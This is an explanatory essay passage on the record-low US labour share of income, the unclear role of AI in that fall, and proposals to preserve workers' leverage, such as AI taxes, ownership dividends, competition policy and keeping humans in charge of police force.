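Workers' share of income in the United States began to fall long before modern AI. Pay and benefits were 52.8 per cent of income in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest on record, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that a similar series for non-farm businesses peaked at 66.2 per cent in 1960 and has mostly stayed between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates the start of the decline to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to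 record low* (2026).

A broader measure, pay and benefits as a share of the whole economy's income, was 49.6 per cent in the third quarter. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), this puts 2026 on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

AI may have contributed to the latest drop, but these figures cannot show how much. If it were already replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour should be growing unusually fast. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports growth of 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter, which is close to the average since the Second World War. Forecasts are little help either. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) found that models differ widely on which occupations are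 most vulnerable to AI.

Workers' share of income is also an imperfect measure of their leverage. A general strike would halt the American economy whether workers received 60 per cent of its income or 50. Workers will lose that power when employers can replace strikers with machines, which could happen in some industries well before it shows up in national accounts.

### Proposals to preserve leverage

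Many proposals would give people money without giving them leverage. Taxing AI companies could replace lost income tax and pay for a basic income. But a government that relied on these taxes would depend on the companies rather than its citizens, which is the condition Drago and Laine warn about. Carvalho expects the companies to demand a say in how their taxes are spent. Countries outside the US might struggle to collect anything, since American firms could shift their profits to tax havens.

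Ownership stakes could be more secure than yearly payments, because courts can protect an owner's property. Since 1982 Alaska has paid each resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, but residents do not own shares in the fund. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half to help balance the budget, and the state's supreme court ruled that he could. Since then legislators have usually paid less than the old formula would have provided, even though every adult citizen can vote. Shares in each person's own name would be harder to take away, but poor people might soon sell them unless the law forbade it.

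Other proposals try to keep people useful or to keep power dispersed. Drago and Laine want developers to build technologies that make human workers more valuable instead of replacing them. Carvalho mainly proposes using competition policy to stop a small group of companies from controlling the supply of artificial labour. He thinks the risk would shrink but not disappear if advanced AI became cheap enough for anyone to run. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

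Limits on automated force would most directly preserve the threat of revolt. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, recommend meaningful human oversight of automated agencies, technologies that protect privacy, and new ways for citizens to take part in government. A government could also require human officers for arrests and any use of force against civilians, so that an order could still fail if enough officers refused it. Governments may resist such limits on their armies for fear of foreign rivals, but this excuse is weaker for police, since a rival gains little when another country limits automation in its police.

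Bullock and colleagues also warn of the opposite danger, a state so weak that private groups with powerful AI can ignore it. Limits on a government's force can leave people unprotected from private groups. In 1878 Congress restricted the army's role in domestic law enforcement. Southern Democrats wanted the restriction because federal soldiers had been protecting Black voters at the polls.
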